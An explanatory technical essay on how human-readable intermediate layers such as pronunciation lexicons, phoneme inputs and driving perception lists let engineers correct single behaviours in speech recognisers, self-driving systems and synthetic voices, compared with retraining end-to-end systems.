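# Human-specified intermediate representations and the targeted correction of learned systems

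## What a human-specified intermediate representation is and how it can be used to correct a system

Many AI systems work in stages. An early stage turns raw input, such as a sound recording or a camera image, into a description, and a later stage turns that description into the output. The description passed between stages is an *intermediate representation*. It is *human-specified* if people fixed its form and meaning in advance rather than leaving them to be learned in training. Examples are phonemes, the speech sounds that linguists use to write down pronunciation, and a list of nearby cars with their positions and speeds. A *modular system* consists of separate stages with human-specified representations between them. Engineers train an *end-to-end system* as a whole from input to output, with no human-specified layer that the output must pass through.

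A readable layer in the middle of a system gives people somewhere to intervene. A *correction point* is a place where a person can change a specific behaviour by changing a named value, entry or rule. A *targeted correction* is a change meant to alter one behaviour and leave all the others as they were. Over roughly the past decade, designers have removed many human-specified layers or made them optional, mostly because the systems performed better without them. Whether this also removed an easy way to repair the systems is a separate question.

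### A speech recogniser and a driving system

*No Need for a Lexicon?* (Sainath, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2017) describes the traditional speech recogniser as three parts that engineers train separately on different data. An acoustic model maps sound to phonemes, and a lexicon, a table of words with their pronunciations, maps phonemes to words. For "knife", the acoustic model should output the phonemes n, ay, f, which the lexicon matches to a spelling with a silent k. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, which is how the system chooses between "I" and "eye".

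The driving version has more stages but the same structure. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which a perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, and a planning module uses the forecasts to choose a path for the car. The modules pass each other information that an engineer can print out and read, such as "a cyclist, 14 metres ahead, moving at 4 metres per second".

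End-to-end counterparts go straight from sound to letters, or from camera images to steering. The term is used loosely, though. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it "overloaded", since many driving systems with the label keep structured layers inside them, and applies it to any system whose learned parts all serve the final driving objective. In the Understanding AI newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo points out that the phrase describes a way of training, and that a network trained this way can still have modules. The narrower definition above is the useful one for correction, which depends on whether the output has to go through the layer that people can read.

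Waymo's design is a borderline case. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the main link between its components is embeddings, lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. The model also produces named objects and road elements, which Waymo uses to check planned paths and run simulations. An engineer can read those objects, but changing one would not necessarily change the path, since the embeddings also carry information about the scene.

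Dividing a system into separate components does not guarantee a layer that people can read. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation that favours supervising how AI systems reason over supervising only their results, uses MuZero as an example. MuZero is a game-playing program with one network that turns observations into states, a second that predicts the next state from a state and an action, and a third that predicts values and moves. Although the second network looks like a model of the world, the states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, because training optimises all three networks together for reward. A person cannot correct part of a state without knowing what it represents.

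### Three ways to correct a modular system

Write x for the input and y for the output. A modular system with one intermediate layer is then

y = g(h(x)), where z = h(x)

and z is in terms that people have fixed. In the speech recogniser h is the acoustic model, z is the phoneme sequence, and g is the lexicon together with the language model. Koh and colleagues use the same form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) for image classifiers that first predict named concepts and then decide from those predictions. Speech researchers often prefer a probabilistic version. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Phonemes vs. Projectors*, connect a speech encoder to a large language model through phonemes and compute

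p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | z), summing over phoneme sequences z,

so that several guesses at the phonemes count in proportion to their probability. In both versions, once z is fixed, x has no further influence on y. If a person puts z′ in place of z, the output is g(z′), whatever h computed.

The simplest correction is to overwrite the intermediate representation z for one input and let the rest of the system run. This changes no parameters, so it can't break the system's behavior on other inputs, but it can't improve it either. Overwriting therefore suits settings where an expert is present for each decision, such as a clinic where a doctor can see that the software has wrongly marked a bone spur on an X-ray. It doesn't suit a self-driving car, which can't wait in traffic for someone to make the correction. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the term "intervenability"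 for the property of a model that makes overwriting useful.

A change to one entry or rule lasts longer. For example, an engineer can correct a word's pronunciation in the lexicon, or widen the gap that the planner must leave beside a cyclist. The change is small and explicit, and it applies to every later input that involves that entry or rule. This will include inputs that nobody had in mind, so the wider gap may leave the car stuck behind a bicycle on a narrow street.

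Finally, engineers can retrain one stage, replacing h with a better h′ and leaving g alone. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, explain that fixed interfaces between services in a safety-critical product let a team check one service on its own and upgrade it without securing the whole system again, provided the service meets its specification. They add that this stops working as perception, prediction and planning come to depend on one another in both directions, because every value that crosses an interface can then be permissible while the car's behaviour is still wrong.

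An end-to-end system has the form y = f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the trained parameters, and the default way to correct it is more training with new data. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* explains that when a network fails in a rare case, engineers add more labelled examples of that case instead of writing code for it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a fleet-scale cycle in which automated systems and rider feedback flag poor driving, the relevant data is extracted and labelled, and retraining, simulation and a safety review follow. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a similar loop for large driving networks in general, with synthetic scenes added for situations too rare or dangerous to collect.

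Retraining a single stage also needs data and computation, but it differs from retraining an end-to-end system in two ways. The labels are simpler (a box around a bicycle instead of a full record of how to drive past it), and the parameters of the other stages stay fixed. In an end-to-end system, changing θ may change any output. Often very few outputs change, but the form of the system does not guarantee this, so engineers have to test for it.

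### Reach, locality, generality and cost

Four quantities are useful for comparing such corrections. *Reach* is the share of a system's errors that people can correct at a given correction point. *Locality* is how far a correction leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, and a new error that the correction causes is a *regression*. *Generality* is how far the correction also works in other cases of the same error. *Resource use* includes labour, data, computation and time, including the time spent looking for regressions, which may be a week even for a one-line edit.

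A standard debugging procedure comes close to measuring reach. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) considers a program that finds Siamese cats by first cropping the cat out of the picture and then classifying its breed. For each mistake, a person replaces the crop with a hand-drawn one and reruns the breed classifier. If the answer is now right, the cropping was at fault. Ng uses this to show a team which component to work on, but the fraction of mistakes fixed this way is also the fraction of errors for which g(z\*) is correct, where z\* is the value z should have had.

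In an invented example, a driving system has a layer z that lists every road user's type, position, speed and predicted path. In one month, reviewers find 1,000 scenes in which the planned path was wrong. Engineers substitute the correct z in each scene and rerun the planner. Where the path is still wrong, they apply another of Ng's tests and ask a skilled driver to plan from the list alone, without the camera images.

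| Result with the right z | Errors | What would remove them |
|---|---|---|
| The planner now gives a good path | 620 | A right value at z |
| The path is still bad, but the driver plans well from the list | 230 | A change to the planner |
| The path is still bad, and the driver also plans badly from the list | 150 | A new kind of entry in z |

The reach of a correction at z is 62 per cent. Changing a rule later in the system may still fix the 230 planner errors. The 150 include scenes where a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. The list has no field for hand signals, so no value in the existing fields would help.

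The 620 is also an upper limit, because those corrections were made one at a time and after the event. Suppose that 400 of the 620 errors occurred because perception labelled cargo bikes as parked vans. The team retrains perception on pictures of cargo bikes, and 320 of the 400 errors go away, a generality of 80 per cent. The team then reruns 10,000 scenes that the car used to handle well, and 10 of them now fail, a locality of 99.9 per cent. If the car handled a million scenes well that month, the same rate means about 1,000 regressions against 320 errors removed. Systems usually behave correctly far more often than incorrectly, so a correction has to be extremely local to be worth making.

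An end-to-end system with the same 1,000 errors would have no z to overwrite. Retraining could in principle fix all 1,000, including the one involving the police officer, whose hand appears in the camera image. But the team would not know beforehand which errors retraining would fix or what else it would change.

### Why designers dropped the layers

The 150 errors in the example are one of the main reasons. If two inputs have the same intermediate description, so that h(x₁) = h(x₂), then g must give them the same output. If the correct outputs differ, the system gets at least one of them wrong, however good g is. Ullrich and colleagues describe two scenes that come close to this. In one, a car passes a school as classes end, and children are about to step out between parked vehicles. In the other, it passes a queue in the right-hand lane of a motorway. Perception reports similar free space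 in both scenes, but the safe speeds differ. Designers can add an entry for schools, and then another for school holidays, but Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that no list of variables is sufficient for driving well. Ng makes the same complaint about phonemes, which linguists invented and which represent speech sounds only imperfectly, so they limit any recogniser forced to use them.

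Errors also compound across stages. If three stages are each right 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three are right in only about 86 per cent of cases (0.95³ ≈ 0.857). Real stages do not fit this calculation exactly, and a later one can sometimes recover from an earlier mistake. Still, *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on joint perception and prediction, acknowledges that modular designs make errors easier to attribute but argues that existing pipelines have shown no practical way to stop errors accumulating while running in real time. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Separate training adds to the problem because, as Guan and colleagues note, a perception module can improve its own detection score with little benefit to planning.

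Human-specified representations also take labour to build and maintain. Experts have to write and update lexicons, and *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) notes that such hand-made resources may contain errors, conflict with the overall training objective and add cost. In driving, engineers could spend years adding rules for rare situations. Waymo calls its industry's early collections of small specialised modules "modular spaghetti" and says they became unmaintainable at scale. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, concedes in Understanding AI's account that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but says Tesla left it because human values were so hard to write as code. His examples, in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, include whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming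 lane.

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, is the best-known general statement of the case against such layers. Sutton argues from the history of AI that building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses search and learning to exploit ever cheaper computation. His examples are chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997; Go, some twenty years later; computer vision; and speech recognition, where statistical methods won a 1970s competition against entries that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

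The speech case is less clear-cut than the essay suggests. Phonemes stayed in use after that defeat and, according to Sainath and colleagues, remained the dominant unit of conventional acoustic models for decades. They are still used today. With only 20 hours of recorded Tatar, Li and colleagues found that a phoneme layer substantially outperformed a learned connection between the same speech encoder and language model. With 960 hours of English, the two performed almost equally well. On clean speech, the best phoneme version got 2.78 per cent of words wrong, against 2.85 per cent for a learned connection on the same phoneme-trained encoder. This fits Ng's view that hand-built structure makes up for missing data and becomes a burden once data is plentiful. Sutton's claim is about the long run, so a result on 20 hours of speech does not refute it, but it does mean that the lesson starts to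 apply at different times in different settings.

Sutton's argument concerns how well systems perform, not how hard it is to repair one behaviour of a system already in use. A method can lower average error while making each remaining error harder to remove. Losing the old layers may also have mattered little, if corrections made there reached few of the important errors or broke too much else. In speech, driving, image classification, robotics and language models, people have tried to correct single behaviours with or without a human-specified layer. The question in these cases is whether the layer let people make the correction with less effort for the same reach, locality and generality, and whether anything has replaced the layer where it is gone.

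## Adding a word to a speech recogniser, with and without a pronunciation lexicon

A conventional speech recogniser can output only the words in its lexicon. It gets a missing name wrong every time, but a person can see that the name is missing and add it. An end-to-end recogniser can in principle spell any word, but it still gets many unusual names wrong, and it has no lexicon in which a person could add or correct an entry.

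### One name in a conventional decoder

The decoder is the part of a recogniser that searches for the best sequence of words. Sainath and colleagues write the conventional one as

D = C ∘ L ∘ G

Each of C, L and G is a finite-state transducer, a network of states and arrows that turns one sequence of symbols into another and puts a cost on each arrow. The sign ∘ means that the output of one transducer is the input of the next. The acoustic model first scores short slices of sound as context-dependent phonemes, which are phonemes told apart by their neighbours (the t in "top" differs from the t in "stop"). C turns these into plain phonemes. L is the lexicon, which turns phonemes into words, and G is the language model, which makes improbable word sequences expensive. The decoder looks for the words with the lowest total cost,

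−log p(sound | phonemes) − λ log p(words)

where λ is the language-model weight, a number that engineers tune. The larger it is, the more G counts against the evidence of the sound.

Apple's *Recognizing speech in live audio*, a sample dictation app for developers, uses the name "Winawer", from a chess opening, as an example. Suppose a user says "play the Winawer variation" to a conventional recogniser whose lexicon lacks the name. No path through L ends in "Winawer", so even if the acoustic model gets every phoneme right, the decoder outputs the best-scoring known words that fit the sound, perhaps "play the win hour variation".

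Apple's sample adds the name with two lines. One gives the spelling and the phonemes, w I n aU @r, in X-SAMPA, which writes phonetic symbols with ordinary keyboard characters. The other gives the phrase "Play the Winawer variation" and a count of 10, which makes the phrase more probable in the language model. In a conventional decoder the second line would matter as much as the first, because "win hour" has the same phonemes as "Winawer" and only the language model, G, can separate them. As an invented example, G might give "win hour" a probability of one in a million after "play the", and an unseen word one in ten million. The output would still be "win hour", even though the lexicon entry is correct. If the phrase count raises "Winawer" to one in a thousand in that position, the output becomes "Winawer". Its probability stays low after other words, so the correction should do little harm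 elsewhere.

Mao, Khassanov and colleagues (2020), in *Approaches to Improving Recognition of Underrepresented Named Entities in Hybrid ASR Systems*, measured the effect of adding names in bulk. They trained a recogniser on conversations mixing Mandarin and English, then tested it on Singaporean students reading passages about local streets. It got every street name outside its lexicon wrong. After they added 506 missing words, with pronunciations from a program trained on the existing lexicon, the error rate on those names fell only to 71.3 per cent. On two test sets of ordinary conversation, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) stayed at 18.6 and 25.8 per cent.

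Mao and colleagues suspect that some of the automatic pronunciations were bad. The language model must also have been a large part of the problem, since further changes to the language modelling brought errors on the unseen names down to 46.2 per cent. These changes gave the rare names some of the learned properties of similar common words, and raised the scores of names among the candidate transcripts. So a new line in the lexicon was necessary but often not enough. The new entries also had a modest effect on the street recording as a whole, cutting the word error rate from 39.1 to 32.1 per cent, or about 18 per cent of the errors, even though the test was full of missing names.

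### Google's comparison of phonemes and letters

By 2017 Google had end-to-end recognisers that output *graphemes* (letters, digits and punctuation marks) and needed neither C nor L. It was unclear whether their accuracy came from training everything together or from the switch to graphemes. Sainath and colleagues trained one network to output graphemes and another of the same kind to output phonemes, from a set of 44, and an end-of-word mark. Both were trained on about 12,500 hours of US voice searches. The phoneme network's highest-scoring outputs then went through a lexicon and a language model.

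With a simpler network, phonemes and graphemes performed about equally, with 9.7 and 9.8 per cent of words wrong respectively. With a stronger network, graphemes did better, with 8.0 per cent wrong against 8.6 for phonemes. The researchers hypothesise that a stronger network gains more from learning sounds, spellings and word order jointly. The gap was much wider when a single network had to cover five other varieties of English. For Indian English, graphemes got 18.4 per cent of words wrong and phonemes 31.6; for British English, the figures were 14.1 and 18.1. The phoneme version used one lexicon for all five varieties, and many of its errors were errors of pronunciation, such as transcribing "Ukip", the name of a British political party, as "You kip".

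But the phoneme version did better on rare names. It correctly transcribed "Charles Lindbergh" and "Head Start Ronkonkoma New York", which the grapheme version wrote as "Charles Lindberg" and "Head Start on Concord New York". Sainath and colleagues credit both the lexicon and the separate language model, which was trained on a billion words of text, so the examples do not show how much the lexicon contributed by itself. The examples are also hand-picked, with no count of how often such errors occur.

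In December 2017, Sainath and Wu reported in *Improving End-to-End Models For Speech Recognition* that their end-to-end system got 5.6 per cent of words wrong, against 6.7 per cent for a strong conventional system. They acknowledged that it could not learn to spell rare words such as names, which was normally the lexicon's job. It also could not yet run in real time, and it still did worse than the production system on live traffic. The problems with speed and live traffic did not last, and by 2023 Prabhavalkar and colleagues described end-to-end models as becoming the prominent approach to speech recognition.

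### Errors that the lexicon caused

In *From Senones to Chenones*, Le, Zhang and colleagues at Facebook (2019) kept the conventional decoder and changed only the contents of the lexicon, L. One version listed the phonemes in each word, and the other listed the letters, so that the "pronunciation" of "hello" was h, e, l, l, o.

In one audiobook, the phonetic version turned "Mademoiselle de Tonnay Charente thinks" into "mademoiselle determination on thinks". Its entry for "Charente" ended in a syllable like "tay", whereas a French speaker ends the word with a t sound. The letter version got the name right but failed on names with misleading spellings, writing "Saint Francis savior" for "Saint Francis Xavier" and "our sueno" for "Arsinoe".

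The "Charente" failure is easier to repair than the "Xavier" one, because anyone who knows French can correct the line for "Charente". In the letter version, the line for "Xavier" is already spelled correctly, and the fault is in what the network has learned about the letter x. But this system still has an L, so a person could try entering a respelling such as "zavier".

*G2G* (Le, Koehler and colleagues, 2019) automated this kind of respelling for Portal, Facebook's video-calling device. The team's letter-based recogniser had been transcribing the contact names Kaity, Liesl and Qifei as "Katie", "Lisa" and "Shi". The team had a speech synthesiser read aloud a corpus of 1.1 million phonetic pronunciations, and a second letter-based recogniser transcribed the audio in conventional English spelling. They used the results to train a program that respells any name, so that "Qifei" becomes "Chiefe",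 and gave the decoder the respellings as extra pronunciations. The word error rate on commands with rare names fell from 10.3 to 9.2 per cent. On commands without contact names it stayed at 11.5 per cent, and the acoustic model needed no retraining. The new entries contained no phonemes, but the knowledge of pronunciation in them came from the phonetic corpus.

The two Facebook studies disagree about which kind of lexicon is better for names. The letter figures here are those from before any respelling.

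| Test | Error with phonemes (%) | Error with letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean recordings: all words | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Audiobooks, clean recordings: characters in proper nouns | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Portal commands without contact names: all words | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Portal commands with typical contact names: all words | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Portal commands with rare contact names: all words | 8.9 | 10.3 |

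The most likely explanation is the quality of the phonetic entries. Three quarters of the corpus behind the Portal system was names. The audiobook lexicon had 200,000 words, and a program had generated some of their pronunciations. The audiobook names also included familiar ones, such as Missouri and Voltaire, which a network can learn from their spelling. A phonetic lexicon seems to have been worth having for rare names, provided that someone had paid linguists to add them.

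### Errors that no entry could fix

Many errors in a transcript have nothing to do with how a word is pronounced. The blog post *Changing My Mind On E2E ASR*, by a former sceptic of end-to-end recognition, starts from the observation that customers usually want a clean transcript, not a record of every sound. Most readers would rather not see the last two words of "I really like him, you know", but the same words have to stay in "you know the answer". A lexicon entry applies wherever the word occurs, so changing the entries for "you" and "know" can't produce both results. A network that takes in the whole sentence and outputs letters can learn the difference from transcripts that people have tidied up.

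The post also argues that if people regularly pronounce a word in a way its dictionary entry does not allow, the acoustic model has to learn to output a phoneme that nobody said. It is then no longer modelling sounds and might as well model letters. The author concedes that conventional systems do drop "um" in practice, because of the language model and the tidied training transcripts. The post reports no experiment, but Google's comparison contains a few errors of this kind. The phoneme version transcribed "easy" as "AZ" in "AZ Metallica songs to play on the guitar", although the entries for both words may have been correct. Sainath and colleagues attribute the error to the chained design, which does not choose between similar-sounding words jointly with the rest.

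So end-to-end training can correct errors that a lexicon cannot. But it corrects whole classes of error at a time, through the training data, so it is of little use to someone who quickly needs one surname recognised correctly.

### Biasing the search towards a list

The main replacement for the lexicon is *contextual biasing*. The user or the app supplies a list of expected words, and the recogniser becomes more likely to output them, without anyone having to write phonemes.

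Huang, Abdel-hamid and colleagues (2020), in *Class LM and Word Mapping for Contextual Biasing in End-to-End ASR*, built such a system at Apple for requests like "call Jain Smith", which a recogniser will tend to spell "Jane". In the training transcripts they put tags around contact names and app names, so that the network learned where in a sentence to expect one. In use, when a candidate transcript reaches an opening tag, the search can enter a graph of that user's own contacts, spelled out in word fragments, and it leaves the graph at the closing tag. The score of a path inside the graph at step t could simply be

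S_t = log P_b + λ_c log P_c

where P_b is the network's probability for the next fragment, P_c is the fragment's probability according to the list (higher for names that the user needs often), and λ_c is a weight. But the logarithm of a probability is negative, so listed names would always lose points that other words kept. Huang and colleagues therefore score paths outside the graph as

S_t = log P_b + λ_b Γ_t

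where Γ_t is the average of log P_c over all the paths currently inside the graph, or zero if there are none. Their best weights were λ_c = 0.1 and λ_b = 1. If a single listed path is active and its log P_c is −2, that path loses 0.2 and every path outside loses 2. The listed name gains 1.8 on its rivals at that step, which multiplies its odds by about six.

On 13,000 requests rich in names, the list cut the word error rate from 18.1 to 14.4 per cent without the second formula, and to 9.0 per cent with it. On 21,000 requests without names, the rate rose from 8.4 to 8.5 per cent. This is very good locality for a correction made by typing a name or reading it from an address book.

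But the bonus is only added to the network's own score. If the network gives part of a foreign surname a probability of one in a million, multiplying that by six will not be enough for the name to be recognised. A bonus large enough to fix this would also make listed names appear in transcripts where nobody had said them. Medallia's *Custom vocabulary*, the documentation for a transcription product, warns that a poorly matched list may produce more false positives and recommends listing short phrases instead of single words.

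Huang and colleagues handled such surnames with Apple's old pronunciation dictionary. For each rare name, they looked up or generated the phonemes, then searched for more common words with the same sound. "Vandendriessche" became "Vanden Drey Eske". Both spellings went on the list, and the system printed the real name when it recognised either one. In a better-trained version of the system, the error rate on requests with names was 15.3 per cent with no list, 6.5 per cent with the plain list and 4.5 per cent with both spellings. The dictionary therefore removed nearly a third of the errors that remained with the plain list, even though the system was designed to work without one. The error rate on other requests was 5.2 per cent with either list. The full method made recognition about 10 per cent slower.

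### When spelling and sound disagree

Other researchers build the list into the network. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Huber and Waibel, 2025) does this with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. A small encoder turns each listed word into one vector of numbers. At every step the decoder compares its state with each of these vectors and can output the whole listed word as if it were one more item in its vocabulary. The lists used in training have up to 200 entries, which include the right words but are mostly distractors, so the network learns to connect a word's spelling with its sound. It can then do this for words that were not in its training data.

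The connection fails when a word is not pronounced the way its spelling suggests. Huber and Waibel's example is *Lottia*, a genus of sea snails. The recogniser had the name on its list but wrote "Lodea" in one sentence and "Latia" in another. The search method has the same weakness because P_b also comes from a network that has learned typical spellings. Huber and Waibel write that in such cases users of a text-only list "have no effective way to correct this". Adding phonetic information to the list would help, but most users find it hard to write.

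Their remedy is to store the wrong word with its correction when a user changes, for example, "Lodea" to "Lottia". The system then compares the sound with the vector for "Lodea", which evidently matches what the speaker said, and prints "Lottia". The wrong word serves as a phonetic entry, so the user only has to fix a transcript.

To test this, Huber and Waibel collected 1,360 rare words from YouTube videos and kept the 94 that the recogniser got wrong in at least two utterances even with the word on its list. In the resulting 300 utterances, the recogniser got 82.8 per cent of the listed words wrong. They compared their method with search-and-replace, which replaces "Lodea" with "Lottia" in the finished text. Both methods could use only corrections from other utterances.

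| Method | Listed words wrong, one correction per word (%) | Listed words wrong, up to four corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace | 46.2 | 34.6 |
| Wrong word's vector | 30.6 | 26.9 |
| Both together | 24.5 | 21.6 |

The error rate on all other words stayed at about 6 per cent throughout. The vector method generalises better than search-and-replace because it doesn't need the recogniser to repeat exactly the same mistake. For example, a correction of "Lodea" can also catch the utterance transcribed as "Latia".

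These results make the remark that users have no effective way to correct such errors look too strong. Even simple search-and-replace removed nearly half of the errors after one example per word. Few of the rare words had this problem, since only 7 per cent failed persistently once they were on the list. A user of an ordinary list-based system, however, cannot specify how those words sound. The new method cannot help when the recogniser leaves the word out altogether, and it may introduce errors when the word to be replaced is a common one. One of the test corrections turned "PayPal" into "PIPOW", the name of a software framework, and a user who kept that pair might find PIPOW in a later conversation about payments. Huber and Waibel suggest limiting such pairs to the session in which they arose.

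Newer recognisers use a large language model for the later stages, and adding a phoneme layer does not by itself let a person correct a word by editing a lexicon entry. The 2026 system of Li, Dong and colleagues connects a speech encoder to a language model through phonemes. A person can read the phonemes and could overwrite them for one recording, but the language model now converts them to spelling, which the lexicon L used to do. If the phonemes of a surname are right and the spelling is wrong, there is no entry to edit. The phoneme layer also hardly improved accuracy once training speech was plentiful, so developers of recognisers for widely spoken languages have little reason to add one for accuracy.

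### Phonetic fields in commercial recognisers

Companies that sell speech recognition have gone through the same change, and their documentation shows what customers can still correct. Micro Focus' *Custom Word Databases* describes a product that includes both legacy and new models. The legacy models have a finite vocabulary and never detect words outside it. The new models have no such limit but may still get uncommon words, such as product names, wrong.

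Amazon Transcribe, a speech recognition service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, no longer uses the pronunciations that customers enter for custom words. AWS's *Amazon Transcribe enhances custom vocabulary with custom pronunciations and display forms* (2019) announced in March 2019 that customers could enter a pronunciation for each custom word in the International Phonetic Alphabet. A second column, "SoundsLike", took ordinary letters. AWS's *Creating a custom vocabulary using a table* now tells customers to leave both columns empty because the service ignores them. Customers can still list a word and choose how it appears in the transcript. The guide gives no reason for the change. The change does not seem to cover every Amazon product, since AWS's *Character set for Amazon Transcribe Medical* still lists the phonetic characters that customers may use in the medical version.

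Apple still accepts phonemes, but only in part of its software. *SFCustomLanguageModelData*, Apple's reference page for the tool behind the Winawer example, documents a function that lists the phonetic symbols available for each language. The sample app passes its chess names to a module called DictationTranscriber. According to Pipe, a company that makes recording software, this module runs the same speech model as Apple's older on-device recogniser. Apple also offers SpeechTranscriber, which runs a newer model. In a developer-forum thread, *SpeechAnalyzer > AnalysisContext lack of documentation*, Apple says that even a plain list of expected words currently helps only DictationTranscriber.

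IBM kept a pronunciation field but changed what it does. Customers spell the sound in ordinary letters, such as "shuchesnie" for the surname Sczcesny, and can give up to five versions. *Working with corpora and custom words for large speech models*, IBM's 2025 guide, explains that by default these entries fine-tune the model, so a change takes effect only after training. In models with what IBM calls improved customisation, training time grows in proportion to the number of words added. IBM does not promise that the model will then transcribe the word correctly. If the recogniser already gets the sound right and only the written form is wrong, customers can mark an entry as "mapping only". The service then skips training and replaces the text afterwards, for example changing "hilton honors" to "HHonors".

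Other vendors have kept more of the lexicon-based approach. Speechmatics has an optional "sounds like" field for words whose pronunciation is not obvious, and recommends at most 1,000 entries per job. Microsoft's *Structured text phonetic pronunciation data* describes how customers write pronunciations syllable by syllable in the company's own phonetic alphabet. Here too, though, the entries are used to train a custom model rather than looked up by the decoder.

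In June 2026 a developer asked how to give Siri, Apple's voice assistant, a list of names for each user. An Apple engineer replied, in the forum thread *Custom vocabulary for speech and entity resolution*, that speech recognition in the rebuilt Siri had improved and that custom vocabulary "may not be necessary". The engineer advised developers to add their apps' items to Spotlight, the device's search index, to help Siri recognise them. That may well be enough for most names, but the engineer gave no way to enter a pronunciation for a name that Siri still gets wrong.

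## Correcting one mispronounced word in synthetic speech

A text-to-speech system, or voice, turns spelling into sound, the reverse of what a speech recogniser does. Conventional voices used a pronunciation lexicon much like the recogniser's. A single entry had more effect in a voice than in a recogniser, because no language model could override the phonemes a person had entered. End-to-end voices convert letters to audio without a lexicon. Some developers have since restored phonemes as an optional input, and researchers have found ways to correct a word inside the network.

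### One entry in a conventional voice

Suppose a conventional synthetic voice has to read "Siobhan owes £12". Text normalisation first turns "£12" into "twelve pounds", usually with hand-written rules. A lexicon then supplies the phonemes of each word. If a word is missing from the lexicon, a letter-to-sound model trained on the lexicon predicts its phonemes from the spelling. The last stage turns the phonemes into audio.

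If a text-to-speech system mispronounces "Siobhan", a person can add one line to its pronunciation dictionary with the phonemes for "shi-VAWN". The system will use those phonemes in every later sentence that contains the name. The stage that turns phonemes into audio doesn't need retraining, because it has already learned these sounds from other words. The dictionary entries for other words don't change.

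Correcting a word sometimes takes more than changing one entry in the pronunciation dictionary. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (Van Esch, 2024) gives the example of "Houston", which starts like "hew" in the name of the Texan city and like "how" in New York's Houston Street. Changing the entry to correct the street name would make the system mispronounce the city, so it needs two entries and a rule that chooses between them by context. An entry also covers only one written form, so "Siobhan's" may need its own entry or a rule for endings.

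### Words that end-to-end voices get wrong

An end-to-end voice learns pronunciation from recordings and their transcripts, which contain far fewer different words than a lexicon. *Analysis of Pronunciation Learning in End-to-End Speech Synthesis* (Taylor and Richmond, 2019) examines LJ, a widely used set of recordings of one reader. The 24 hours of speech contain about 226,000 words but only 14,750 different ones, compared with about 145,000 in Combilex, an English lexicon.

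When tested on words that none of the recordings contained, a letter-to-sound model trained on 105,937 entries from Combilex got 4.9 per cent wrong. The best model trained only on the words in the LJ transcripts got 42.5 per cent wrong.

Taylor and Richmond then trained an end-to-end voice and had it say 200 of the test words. An expert listener understood 79 of the 100 words that the LJ letter-to-sound model had got right. The voice also tended to fail on the other 100, which the model had got wrong, especially foreign words, names with difficult spellings and words whose letters suggest the wrong sound. It pronounced "Siobhan" roughly as "see-oh-ban" and "anchoring" with the ch of "church". The test used one listener and hand-picked words, so it can't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use. For a rough figure, they cite Tacotron 2, an end-to-end voice of the time, which mispronounced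 something in 6 of 100 utterances.

More recordings help, but with diminishing returns, since each extra hour contains fewer new words. Some pronunciations are also arbitrary. As van Esch points out, a network cannot infer "twelve" from "12" if "12" never appears in its training data, and nothing in the spelling of "deadmau5", a musician's name, shows that the 5 stands for an s. *CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice from Alibaba trained on a million hours of speech. It still got about 7.6 per cent of words wrong on a set of hard English sentences containing rare words, tongue twisters and technical terms, compared with 3.7 per cent on ordinary sentences.

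### Putting phonemes back into the text

The most direct remedy is to train an end-to-end speech model to accept phonemes as well as letters. *Deep Voice 3* (2017) describes an early version. Each time a sentence came up in training, each word had a fixed probability of being replaced by its phonemes, so the network learned to read both. Users could then correct a mispronunciation with a phoneme dictionary and leave all other words as letters.

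CosyVoice 3 does the same for Chinese and English. Du and colleagues added training examples in which phonemes replace some English words, and pinyin, the standard romanisation, replaces some Chinese characters. They chose only words and characters with a single pronunciation. For a word such as "lead", which has two pronunciations, a program would sometimes insert the wrong phonemes, and the network would learn that the phonemes in its input do not always match the sound.

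Users' phonemes corrected 17 of 24 mispronunciations when Du and colleagues let a program convert any word to phonemes, and all 24 when it converted only words with a single pronunciation. The test is small, and a method that failed on one word in ten would still have about an 8 per cent chance of a perfect score. The researchers do not report whether the corrections affected the rest of the sentence.

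Writing phonemes into the text by hand corrects one occurrence of a word at a time, so "Houston" can have different phonemes in two places. To correct a word everywhere, a program has to insert the phonemes from a dictionary, and van Esch objects that something must then decide when to use them. Mixed input therefore needs the same linguistic resources as a conventional voice, at least for the words the network gets wrong.

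Developers can also add pronunciation control after a model has been trained. CosyVoice 2 accepts only ordinary text and is weaker in Japanese than in English or Chinese. Kato's *UtterTune* (2025) adds pronunciation control to it using LoRA, a method that trains small extra matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed.

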